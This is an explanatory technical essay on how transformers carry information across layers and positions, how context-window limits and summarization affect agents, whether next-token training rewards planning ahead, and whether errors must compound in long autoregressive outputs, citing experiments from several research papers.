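Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down to lower layers. In the equations of *See What I See, Know What I Think*, a layer's keys and values come from the hidden states that enter it, so they reflect only the layers below. If a result first appears in the output of layer 60, later positions can read it only in layer 61 or higher.

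A plan's usefulness therefore depends on how early in the text and how low in the network it forms. If "night" first formed in layer 75, the model could use it only in the last five layers of processing each later word. That might be enough to raise one word's score above another's, but it would leave few layers for working out which phrases lead naturally to "night".

The final layer's output can't reach later positions through attention. It affects them only through the chosen token, which becomes the input at the next position. A choice from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens carries at most about 18 bits, while the final hidden state in Llama 3 70B consists of 8,192 numbers. Designs such as Coconut feed a hidden state back in as input, but ordinary models don't.

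However long the text is, a chain of results in which each depends on the one before can pass through no more layers than the network has, unless the model writes some of the intermediate results down. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep track of a changing situation, and this limit may explain part of what it found. In one task, balls lie under cups, a long list of instructions swaps the cups, and the model has to say where the balls end up. A patient person could do this perfectly by remembering only the current arrangement.

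With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the commercial models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often did no better than naive guessing on this task and on two others involving piles of coins and a list of market orders. The models could not use code. Some open models tried to write out every swap and ran out of tokens, and one Qwen model had only reached table 58 when it did. Yen and colleagues think this points to a fundamental limit in how current models use their hidden states. Depth is probably not the whole explanation, since a model that misses one swap among thousands also gets the wrong answer.

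### When the window fills

If a request exceeds the context window and nobody has prepared for that, the task stops. He's agent had used 168,242 tokens after its third turn, and its next request came to 332,821 tokens. With a 200,000-token window, the system would have rejected that request and the agent would have stopped halfway through the job.

The crudest remedy is truncation, where the program deletes the oldest text and runs the network on what remains. This can remove the user's original instructions, which tend to come first.

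A program can also delete old entries from the cache and keep the newer ones, which is called a sliding window. Singh describes a version called StreamingLLM that keeps the first few tokens of a text along with the most recent ones. It can run for millions of tokens in a fixed amount of memory, but can't look up anything from the part it dropped. Other methods estimate which entries later tokens are most likely to need and keep those. One of them, SnapKV, nearly matches the full cache on standard long-text benchmarks while keeping about a quarter of the entries or less. But when an answer could depend on any earlier detail, quality drops suddenly once a program discards too much.

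The rule that the cache adds no information has an exception when the program deletes some of its entries. The network computed the remaining entries while the deleted text was still in the window, so they can hold information about that text that the program could not recover by running the network on the remaining tokens. Truncating the text and recomputing the cache from what is left removes this information.

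Some models have sliding windows built into the network. The primer *Gemma 4* describes how Google DeepMind's model alternates between local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, and global layers, which attend to the whole text. For a text of n tokens, a local layer with a window of w tokens computes about n × w attention scores instead of n². With 256,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, that is 256 times fewer. The global layers still carry distant information, and it can also travel through the local layers in stages, because each one passes on what the layer below it gathered.

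For conversations and agents, developers now often rely on summaries. For example, Anthropic's chat app summarizes earlier messages when a conversation approaches the limit, at least for paying users who have code execution switched on. In a test with the agent that read eight reviews, summarization was set to begin at 180,000 tokens. The model condensed its work so far into 2,783 tokens, and the next turn had an input of only 5,635 tokens.

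He then checked the summary for six details. It contained all three central facts, such as the 18-day lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures from the reviews' appendices. This was one run, and the check only searched for short strings such as "18" and "60", which could have matched something else. The agent's log may show the harm from summarizing more clearly. The task required a written note on the second group of organisms, and the summary listed that note as still missing, but the agent ran two searches and delivered its final answer without recording one.

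File contents are easier to handle because an agent can read a file again. In another of He's runs, the program replaced old file contents with a short placeholder and kept the record that the agent had read them. The input peaked at 173,137 tokens, about half the original 335,279.

When the program replaces old text with a summary, it also discards the old cache and builds a new one from the summary, so a plan that existed only in the hidden states at the deleted positions is lost. A plan can survive only if the model wrote it down, either in the summary or in separate notes. Anthropic reports that such notes help Claude Fable 5 with tasks that run to millions of tokens.

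### How performance falls with length

Models often lose accuracy long before the window is full. How much they lose depends on whether they have to find something in the text or work something out from it. The models that Yen and colleagues tested were close to perfect at finding facts, even in very long inputs. On tasks that required tracking changes or learning a pattern, scores fell by up to 80% as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

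The decline in pattern learning is more surprising, because a longer input gives the model more examples to learn from. In one task, a model sees many games by a particular chess player and predicts that player's next move in a new position. Strong models improved at first, but their scores fell as the input grew longer.

A test called GraphWalks shows the same split in a single model. It fills the prompt with the links of a large network of points and asks questions about them. Agentpedia, a website that summarized Anthropic's results from June 2026, reports these scores out of 100:

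| Model | Following links over several steps, 256,000 tokens | Following links over several steps, 1 million tokens | Finding direct links to a point, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

At a million tokens, Mythos 5 had a nearly perfect score on tasks that needed only one step, but scored 18 points lower when it had to combine several steps. Its score also fell less than the older model's as the input grew, by 11.7 points compared with 17.8. Newer models seem to be getting better at handling long inputs. In June 2025, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model* reported that o3's score on questions about long stories had dropped sharply at 192,000 tokens, just short of its context limit.

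Performance also drops on ordinary questions about documents, by a smaller but still considerable amount. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median drop of 10.4 percentage points. Many models also made up answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned, and for Llama 3.3 70B the rate rose from 42% to 54%. One model didn't get worse at all, so the loss isn't inevitable, at least over that range.

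Researchers disagree about whether more written reasoning helps. In *CL-bench* (2026), which asks models to learn new material from the prompt and apply it, every model did worse with longer contexts. The best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 16.2% of the tasks with contexts over 32,000 tokens. Extra reasoning helped more models on these tasks than on shorter ones. In the tests by Yen and colleagues, open models scored higher with 16,000 tokens for reasoning than with 8,000, but increasing the limit to 32,000 helped little. Perhaps reasoning helps more when the difficulty is in applying a rule than when a model has to go through thousands of small changes one by one.

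One likely cause of the decline is competition for attention. The weights at each position add up to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others, as Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind explained in The Decoder's report. Suppose only one earlier token matters, and its score is 10 points higher than that of every other token. That token gets 96% of the weight under the softmax formula in a text of 1,000 tokens, 18% in a text of 100,000 and 2% in a text of a million. A network can make up for this by learning to widen the gap between the scores. A gap of 17 points would bring the weight back to about 96% at a million tokens, but the network will learn to produce it only if training rewards doing so.

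Many models may not have had enough training on long texts. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that scores on a reading task held steady up to a certain text length and then dropped from about 0.55 to 0.3, even though the text still fit within a window of 128,000 tokens. It attributes the drop to the models having adapted mainly to short and medium texts.

None of this should interfere with planning a rhyme, since a model writing the second line of a couplet only has to look back about ten tokens to the line break. An outline formed at the start of a book-length text but never written down would be much harder to use, because the model would have to find it among hundreds of thousands of token positions.

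## Why training on the next token can reward preparation for later ones

A transformer can store a plan in its hidden states, and pretraining can reward it for doing so even though it scores only next-token predictions. A good prediction of the next token often depends on what comes after it. Training also adjusts the computation at each position according to how well the network predicts later tokens.

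### Teacher forcing and the loss

During pretraining, the network produces a next-token distribution at each position in a finished text, and the training program looks up the token that comes next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that token's probability. Suppose a training text reads "So long and thanks for your help". The model in the earlier example gave "your" a probability of 0.15, so the loss is −log 0.15, or about 1.90. If the text had continued with "all", which had a probability of 0.44, the loss would have been about 0.82.

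The network then predicts the word after "So long and thanks for your", even though it would more likely have written "all" than "your". This is **teacher forcing**, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes as predicting each token from the true context in the training text. When the model generates text, it predicts from its own tokens instead, so teacher forcing gives it no practice in handling its own errors. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) try to correct this drawback in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*. Teacher forcing makes training faster because, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains, the program has all the true tokens beforehand and can train on every position of a text in parallel.

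The loss for a whole text is the sum over its positions:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Scoring a text one token at a time gives the same total as scoring it whole. The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is the logarithm of the product of their probabilities, and by the chain rule this product is the probability the model gives the whole text. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, therefore describe next-token training as exact maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights to make the training texts as probable as possible.

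### What the next word depends on

If the unfinished sentence "When she grows up, she wants to be" continues with "an engineer" in 70% of cases and "a doctor" in 30%, the right probability for the article "an" as the next word is 0.7.

A model that gives "an" this probability has an average loss of 0.61 at the article. A model that ignored the professions and used only the general frequencies of the two articles, with 0.15 for "an" and 0.85 for "a", would have an average loss of 1.38. Information about which noun is likely to follow therefore reduces the loss at the article itself.

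Every token's correct probability is likewise the total probability of all texts that continue with it, divided by the total for all texts that share the same preceding tokens. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that every distribution over texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, and vice versa. The chain rule itself therefore does not limit planning.

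A model predicting a strong chess player's next move will do better if it works out where the move leads. For this reason, janus (2023) argues in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that pretraining gives models an incentive to think about the future.

This doesn't prove that a model represents "engineer" before it writes "an". It may instead have learned a direct association between certain sentences and certain articles. That association would be enough for a phrase the model has seen thousands of times, but it would be less reliable for a new sentence about someone who inspects bridges for a living.

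### Scores that carry the value of all continuations

Blondel and colleagues also worked out what the next-token scores have to contain. They compare language models with energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Because the score covers the whole text, such a model can give a couplet a high score if it rhymes. But turning the scores into probabilities requires adding up the exponentials for every possible text.

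To connect the two, divide a text's total score into pieces. Write r(s, y) for the piece that belongs to adding token y to the text s. (If the score doesn't divide naturally, the last token can carry all of it.) A language model gives every text the same probability as the energy-based model if its next-token scores q are:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(sy)

V(sy) = log Σ_z exp q(sy, z)

Here sy is the text with y added, and z runs over all the tokens that could follow. V is the value of everything that could come after y. The formula is recursive because V depends on the scores one step later, which depend on the scores one step after that, and so on until the stop token, where q equals r.

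Suppose "a" has a score r of 1 and "an" has a score of 0, because "a" is more common in English. The text must then end with either "doctor" after "a", with a score of 0, or "engineer" after "an", with a score of 1.85.

| Next token | Own score r | Value of continuations V | Next-token score q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an | 0 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.70 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The scores r alone would give "a" a probability of 0.73. Adding the value of the continuations makes "an" more likely than "a". If "an artist" were also possible, with the same score as "an engineer", the value after "an" would rise by log 2 to 2.54, and the probability of "an" would rise to 0.82.

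No program could apply this formula directly to ordinary text, because there are too many possible continuations to add up. But training doesn't have to calculate the sums, because Blondel and colleagues proved that if the scores can take any values, the scores that minimize the teacher-forcing loss already include the value of all continuations. They checked this with synthetic languages small enough for a computer to sum over every possible text. A language model and an energy-based model, both transformers, reached the same minimum loss.

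The formula also applies to later training, in which developers reward a model for good complete answers while keeping it close to the original. If they reward only a correct final result, the ideal score for the first word includes the rewards that could follow from it.

### What the proof leaves open

The result shows that next-token scores can represent any amount of foresight, but not that a trained network has learned such scores. The proof treats the scores as a table with a separate, freely adjustable entry for every context and next token, while a real network has to compute them all with a limited number of weights.

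Blondel and colleagues show that some transformer can approximate the table as closely as desired, though this may require hidden states that grow with the vocabulary. They also bound the effect of errors in the scores. If no score is off by more than ε and texts have at most T tokens, the log probabilities the two models assign to a text differ by at most 2Tε on average. For texts of 100 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, that limit is 2, or a factor of about seven in probability. The actual difference may be smaller, but the limit grows with the length of the text.

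Learning the scores may also be hard. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has to estimate the value of all possible futures from the past alone, and that their proof ignores the errors that remain after training. Dai and Du explain why the estimate can be difficult even when the rule behind it is simple. Checking whether a finished couplet rhymes only requires comparing two words, but giving the first word of the second line its exact probability requires accounting for every line that starts with that word and ends in a rhyme.

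This matters for the dispute over why models trained to predict the next token fail a path-finding task. Some researchers blame the training objective, while Blondel and colleagues argue that a model that solves the task would minimize the objective, but training fails to find it. Under either explanation, the user gets a model that fails the task.

A model that reached the minimum loss wouldn't necessarily store a plan either. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can predict every next token correctly without a hidden state that summarizes all the information relevant to later tokens. Attention lets it look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them.

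### How later tokens train earlier positions

Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its hidden states. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if the weight were slightly larger. These rates of change form the gradient. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The calculation follows every path by which a weight affected the loss, including those through attention. In the couplet, the hidden states at the line break after "fright," help to predict the first word of the second line. They also help to predict "night" eight words later, because the position just before "night" can use their keys and values through attention. If the network gives "night" too low a probability, the gradient runs from that loss back through attention to the line break, and the weights are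 changed to make the hidden states there more useful for predicting "night".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate this effect with a simple device. Imagine that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The full gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for j ≥ i

The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token, and those with j > i train it to help later positions. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but these counts are a poor guide to the terms' strength. Wu and colleagues measured both parts during the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, and found that the part for the immediate next token was consistently larger.

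The gradient reaches earlier hidden states but not earlier tokens, because the training text is fixed. Pretraining can therefore reward a model for preparing better to predict the later words in that text, but not for choosing a word now that makes later words easier to predict.

Hidden states can become useful to later positions in two ways, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In **pre-caching**, the network computes something that helps predict only later tokens. For example, at the line break it might work out words that rhyme with "fright", although they don't help it predict the next word. **Breadcrumbs** are features that the network computes to predict the next token and that also happen to help with later ones. Recognizing that a text is a poem about fear helps it predict the next word, and later positions can use the same information.

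Neither term means the same thing as planning. A network can pre-cache an intermediate result in arithmetic without representing any later word. In the engineer example, a representation of "engineer" would help the model choose the next word, "an", so it would count as a breadcrumb. It could still meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because it would cause the model to write "engineer" and influence the word before it.

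### Training with those gradients cut

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained networks without the gradient terms for j > i, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their losses no longer change how the network computes them, so anything useful in those states is a breadcrumb. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between an ordinary and a myopic network, measures how much pre-caching helps.

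"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" begins with an artificial task designed to require preparation for later tokens. At each position, the network receives a random number x and the result of a weighted coin toss. On tails, it must output x. On heads, which has probability p, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. The sine of the current number is never needed at its own position, but a two-layer network can compute it there in the first layer, then add up the ten preceding sines in the second. Without this preparation, the network would have to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in a single layer.

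The table shows the error divided by p. A network that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Probability p of heads | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The ordinary networks learned the task, while the myopic ones barely did. Probes also detected the sine of the current number in the ordinary networks' hidden states after the first layer. At p = 0.01, the network learned to compute these sines even though about 90% of them never become useful, because none of the next ten tosses comes up heads.

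The effect on language was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model gave the true token about 11% less probability on average (geometric mean). Access to earlier text lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept about 94% of that benefit. It did slightly better at the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to reuse, but did worse later on.

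Another test measured how much pre-caching reduces accuracy on the next token. A new model learned to predict only the next token while reading earlier hidden states from the trained ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens barely reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the next one. Wu and colleagues concluded that the breadcrumbs explanation mostly holds for models of this size.

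Pre-caching seemed to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family, tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap grew with size from the 70-million-weight model upward. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison because training with and without the cut started from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, not from scratch. Part of the gap may therefore come from larger models losing more when myopic training disrupts what they have already learned. All the passages were also only 64 tokens long, and 2.8 billion weights is small by current standards.

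The effect was larger in arithmetic than in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padding each number with zeros to a length of either five or ten digits. At the ten-digit length, an ordinary model got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic model got 39% right at the five-digit length and only 5% at the ten-digit length. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so the ordinary model can work on the product while processing them. Training doesn't reward the myopic model for doing that, and the longer input seems to make it harder for attention to find the right digits.

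### Later tests

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) repeated the comparison with small four-layer models trained on children's stories. The gap was much larger, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. On average, the myopic models gave the true token less than half as much probability as the ordinary models did.

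This doesn't fit well with the idea that pre-caching matters mainly in large models. The simplest explanation may be that the two groups cut the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues cut it at the earlier hidden states, so a later position could still train the weights that turn those states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues cut it after the keys and values, which also prevents the network from learning how to present earlier information to later positions. They also trained for only 1,000 steps. The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure pre-caching alone, and the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

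Probes could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax doesn't require pre-caching. Only the feature for how far into the story a passage came depended on pre-caching, and that is harder to tell from 64 tokens.

An artificial task shows why some abilities require preparation for later tokens. The network receives ten random tokens and then has to produce whichever token most often followed "A" among them. One layer can mark every position right after an "A", and the next layer can look up the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict random tokens, so a myopic network never learns to make them. The same problem arises in any computation where one attention step prepares information only for another.

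Rofin and colleagues also identified a source of seemingly useless features that Wu and colleagues had not examined. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at others where it does nothing. They call this circuit sharing. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, circuit sharing contributed more than pre-caching to the representation of squares that had no effect on the next move. A probe that finds information about a later word may therefore have found a side effect of weights that are useful at other positions.

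How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's internal computation reveals about the tokens it will produce. On text from an artificial grammar, this information was mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, models trained only on the next token carried a comparatively large amount of information about much later steps. Training on everyday prose, where most words depend heavily on their neighbors, may reward looking far ahead less than training on problems with a distant goal.

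Rofin and colleagues examined Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion weights. They used a tool that breaks the model's hidden states into thousands of features, removed one feature at a time, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mostly affected later predictions were often related to code or the formal structure of a text. The researchers also trained a simple predictor to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a single hidden state. It relied less on features with delayed effects than on those with immediate effects.

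They consider this strong evidence that the ability to predict later tokens comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning. It suggests that most of the information a hidden state contains about the next few words is a by-product of predicting the next one. But the test averages over ordinary text, in which a planned rhyme would be rare. Also, if a representation of "engineer" helps the model choose "an", the test would count it as a feature with an immediate effect.

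## The argument that errors must accumulate

A model that writes one token at a time sometimes picks a wrong one, and the ordinary loop cannot delete it. Since 2023, Yann LeCun has argued that this makes long answers hopeless. Picture all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers forming a small part of it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text out of that part. If e is the same at every token and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

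P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, the formula gives about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. His slides for *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025) repeat the formula but add "assuming independence of errors". According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun had already called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

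Under the same formula, a small reduction in the error rate per step, e, lets a model generate a much longer text before it is likely to fail. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that the chance of success falls to a given level s after ln s / ln(1 − e) steps. It falls to 50% after about 69 steps if the error rate is 1%, and after about 693 steps if the rate is 0.1%. Even if the formula held exactly, whether a model was likely to fail would depend on how small e is and how long the text needs to be.

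### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun's emphasis has since changed. The 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and math among the things autoregressive models are not good for. In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University in April, LeCun took it for granted that AI can write code and win math olympiads, and asked why it can't clear a dinner table. His main complaint was that agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action, without predicting what the action will do. He told the audience that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul in October, he also complained that the consequences of actions go unpredicted, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

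His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build an alternative:

1. An encoder turns an observation, such as a video, into an abstract representation that leaves out details nobody could predict.
2. A world model predicts how an imagined action would change that representation.
3. A search procedure looks for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome meets the goal and respects safety limits.

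LeCun calls the design for learning such predictions JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. For long plans, he proposes stacking several levels. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level sets the goal of reaching the airport, and lower levels work out how to leave the building and get a taxi.

To plan several steps ahead, this design's world model also has to start from its own last prediction, which LeCun's slides describe as working "auto-regressively". Errors could therefore accumulate here too, though the higher levels reduce the risk by predicting fewer details. *From Tokens to States* goes further and treats JEPA and language models as two ends of one spectrum.

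LeCun considers search the important difference. *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), discusses systems in which a language model produces many candidates and a separate network picks the best. LeCun accepts that these systems search, but does not count them as pure language models. Some of his disagreement with other researchers is therefore about what to call a language model.

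### Errors that are not independent

Let eₜ be the chance of an error at token t in a text that has been correct so far. The probability that an n-token answer is correct is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not errors are independent. This product shrinks toward zero as the text grows if eₜ never falls below some fixed value above zero, but not if eₜ falls quickly enough. For example, if eₜ = 1/(t + 1)², the first token is wrong a quarter of the time, but half of all texts stay correct however long they get.

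Errors can also cluster. Suppose two models each get one token in a thousand wrong on average. The first model's errors are independent, so 37% of its 1,000-token texts are correct. The second makes all its errors in a tenth of its texts, where it gets one token in a hundred wrong, so about 90% of its texts are correct. Dependence between errors can also make results worse, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

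Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the risk lies in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Their formula gives the k key tokens one error rate and all other tokens a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

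Splitting the tokens this way changes little by itself. If 9% of tokens are key, each key token has a 1% chance of error, and all other tokens are always right, an answer is correct 40% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 0.01% of the time at 10,000. The decline slows only if key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this because even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions, but they haven't fitted their formula to data.

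### Errors that can be repaired

Whether an error can be repaired depends on what counts as an error. If a reader accepts "Sydney, or rather, Canberra" as a correct answer in the earlier example, the word "Sydney" never took the text out of the correct part of the tree, and e covers only mistakes that no continuation could fix. The formula is then much harder to dispute, but e may be far smaller than the rate of wrong words. If e covers every wrong word, the formula is too pessimistic because it leaves out corrections. The argument looks strongest when someone uses the rate of all wrong words for e but treats each one as impossible to correct.

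*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes testing the formula against a model with two states, on track and off track, but reports no data. Suppose a text on track goes wrong with probability e = 0.001 per token, and a text off track recovers with probability r = 0.05 per token. The probability of being on track settles where errors and recoveries balance, at r / (e + r) = 0.05 / 0.051, or about 98%.

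*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a third state, permanent failure. The last column below assumes that a text that has gone off track also has a 0.001 probability per token of becoming impossible to repair.

| Tokens | On track, no repair | On track, with repair | On track, with repair and some permanent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 98% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 98% | 81% |
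| 100,000 | practically 0% | 98% | 14% |

Permanent failures bring back the exponential decline, but it is about fifty times slower. The result depends heavily on the repair rate r. If r were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, a text in the two-state model would be on track only 9% of the time in the long run.

Ending on track is also a weaker standard than making no mistakes. In the two-state model, a text of 10,000 tokens goes wrong about ten times, for an average of 20 tokens each time. That may be acceptable in working notes that lead to an answer, but not in a contract that nobody will edit.

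### Exposure bias

LeCun's formula keeps e constant, but an older worry is that e rises after a mistake. Because of teacher forcing, a model that makes an odd choice may have to continue a kind of text it never saw in training. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use **exposure bias**. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish these errors, which occur when the model generates text, from a failure to learn the right predictions during training.

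*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compares the problem to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. A program that copies a careful driver may never see how to steer back from the edge of the road. If the average error per step is ε, the total over T steps lies between Tε, where mistakes have no further effect, and T²ε, where each mistake makes later ones more likely. With ε = 0.001 and 100 tokens, the total is between 0.1 and 10 errors.

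The mismatch is only partial because people's texts contain mistakes and corrections that a model can learn from. According to Sinha and colleagues, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015. With this method, a model trains on text it wrote and can learn to react to its own mistakes. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

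### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names a word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

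To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect, so length alone wasn't the problem for them. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Because the researchers changed the history themselves, this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. This is probably because a model trained to continue text predicts more wrong totals when the text already contains a series of them.

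Larger models were just as susceptible to earlier errors, but reasoning models were not. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to those answers, so they may have avoided the errors' influence without detecting them. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models failed when asked to add up more than about six words at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If LeCun's formula applied to these steps, GPT-5 would make an error about once every 10,000 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

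### Error rates in long tasks

Agents working on realistic tasks show a similar pattern. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of up to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents solved the task after that mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and they never detected the mistake in 38.5%. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

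Hard tasks probably explain part of that ratio, since they make every step more likely to fail. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of repeated runs of the same model on the same task. In those runs, when an agent's tool call departed from the usual path, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a sudden drop in accuracy on repetitive tasks, usually somewhere between 10 and 300 items, which is far too few to fill a context window. Both results contradict the assumption that the error rate e is constant, and they suggest that long tasks are harder than LeCun's formula implies.

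Data on overall success is harder to interpret. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, plots how often agents complete tasks against the time a person would need. Ord argued in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute fit the data, but concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't determine whether the risk is constant or falling. If easy and hard tasks each have a constant but different risk, the runs that last longest are mostly on easy tasks, so the average risk appears to fall even though it stays constant within each task.

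Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the risk is constant. If it is, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task. Requiring four successes should therefore cut the longest manageable task to a quarter of its length. In an analysis that Zhao cites, its length fell only by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. This could mean that the risk rises during a task, or that the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard the task is for an AI. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

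### How reasoning models correct themselves

In several experiments, researchers plant an error in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), a model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution to a math problem. A second model then changes a detail, for example turning "1.5" into "15", and the first model finishes the solution. The researchers measure recovery by comparing the first model's success rate on these altered solutions with its success rate on undisturbed ones.

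*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes. The model may correct the planted error openly, reach the right answer without mentioning the error, or carry it through to a wrong answer. When the model carried the error through, its continuation reused more of the planted words than when it silently reached the right answer, so the error had probably influenced the result. A correct answer without an open correction doesn't always show that the model repaired anything, because the written steps may have mattered little to the answer.

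Recovery takes extra tokens. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) measured how many by making seven kinds of changes to a model's own reasoning, and found that even a change of style could impair recovery. It recommends training models to preserve appropriate doubt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites earlier work showing that asking a model to review a finished answer works less reliably without outside feedback. In the running-total task, telling models to check themselves didn't fully solve the problem either.

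### What checkers and tools add

Outside feedback can come from a program that runs the code or checks the proof. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered because error messages and test results revealed them. Agents doing general computer work were more likely to notice an error, but got stuck because they got less feedback from their environment.

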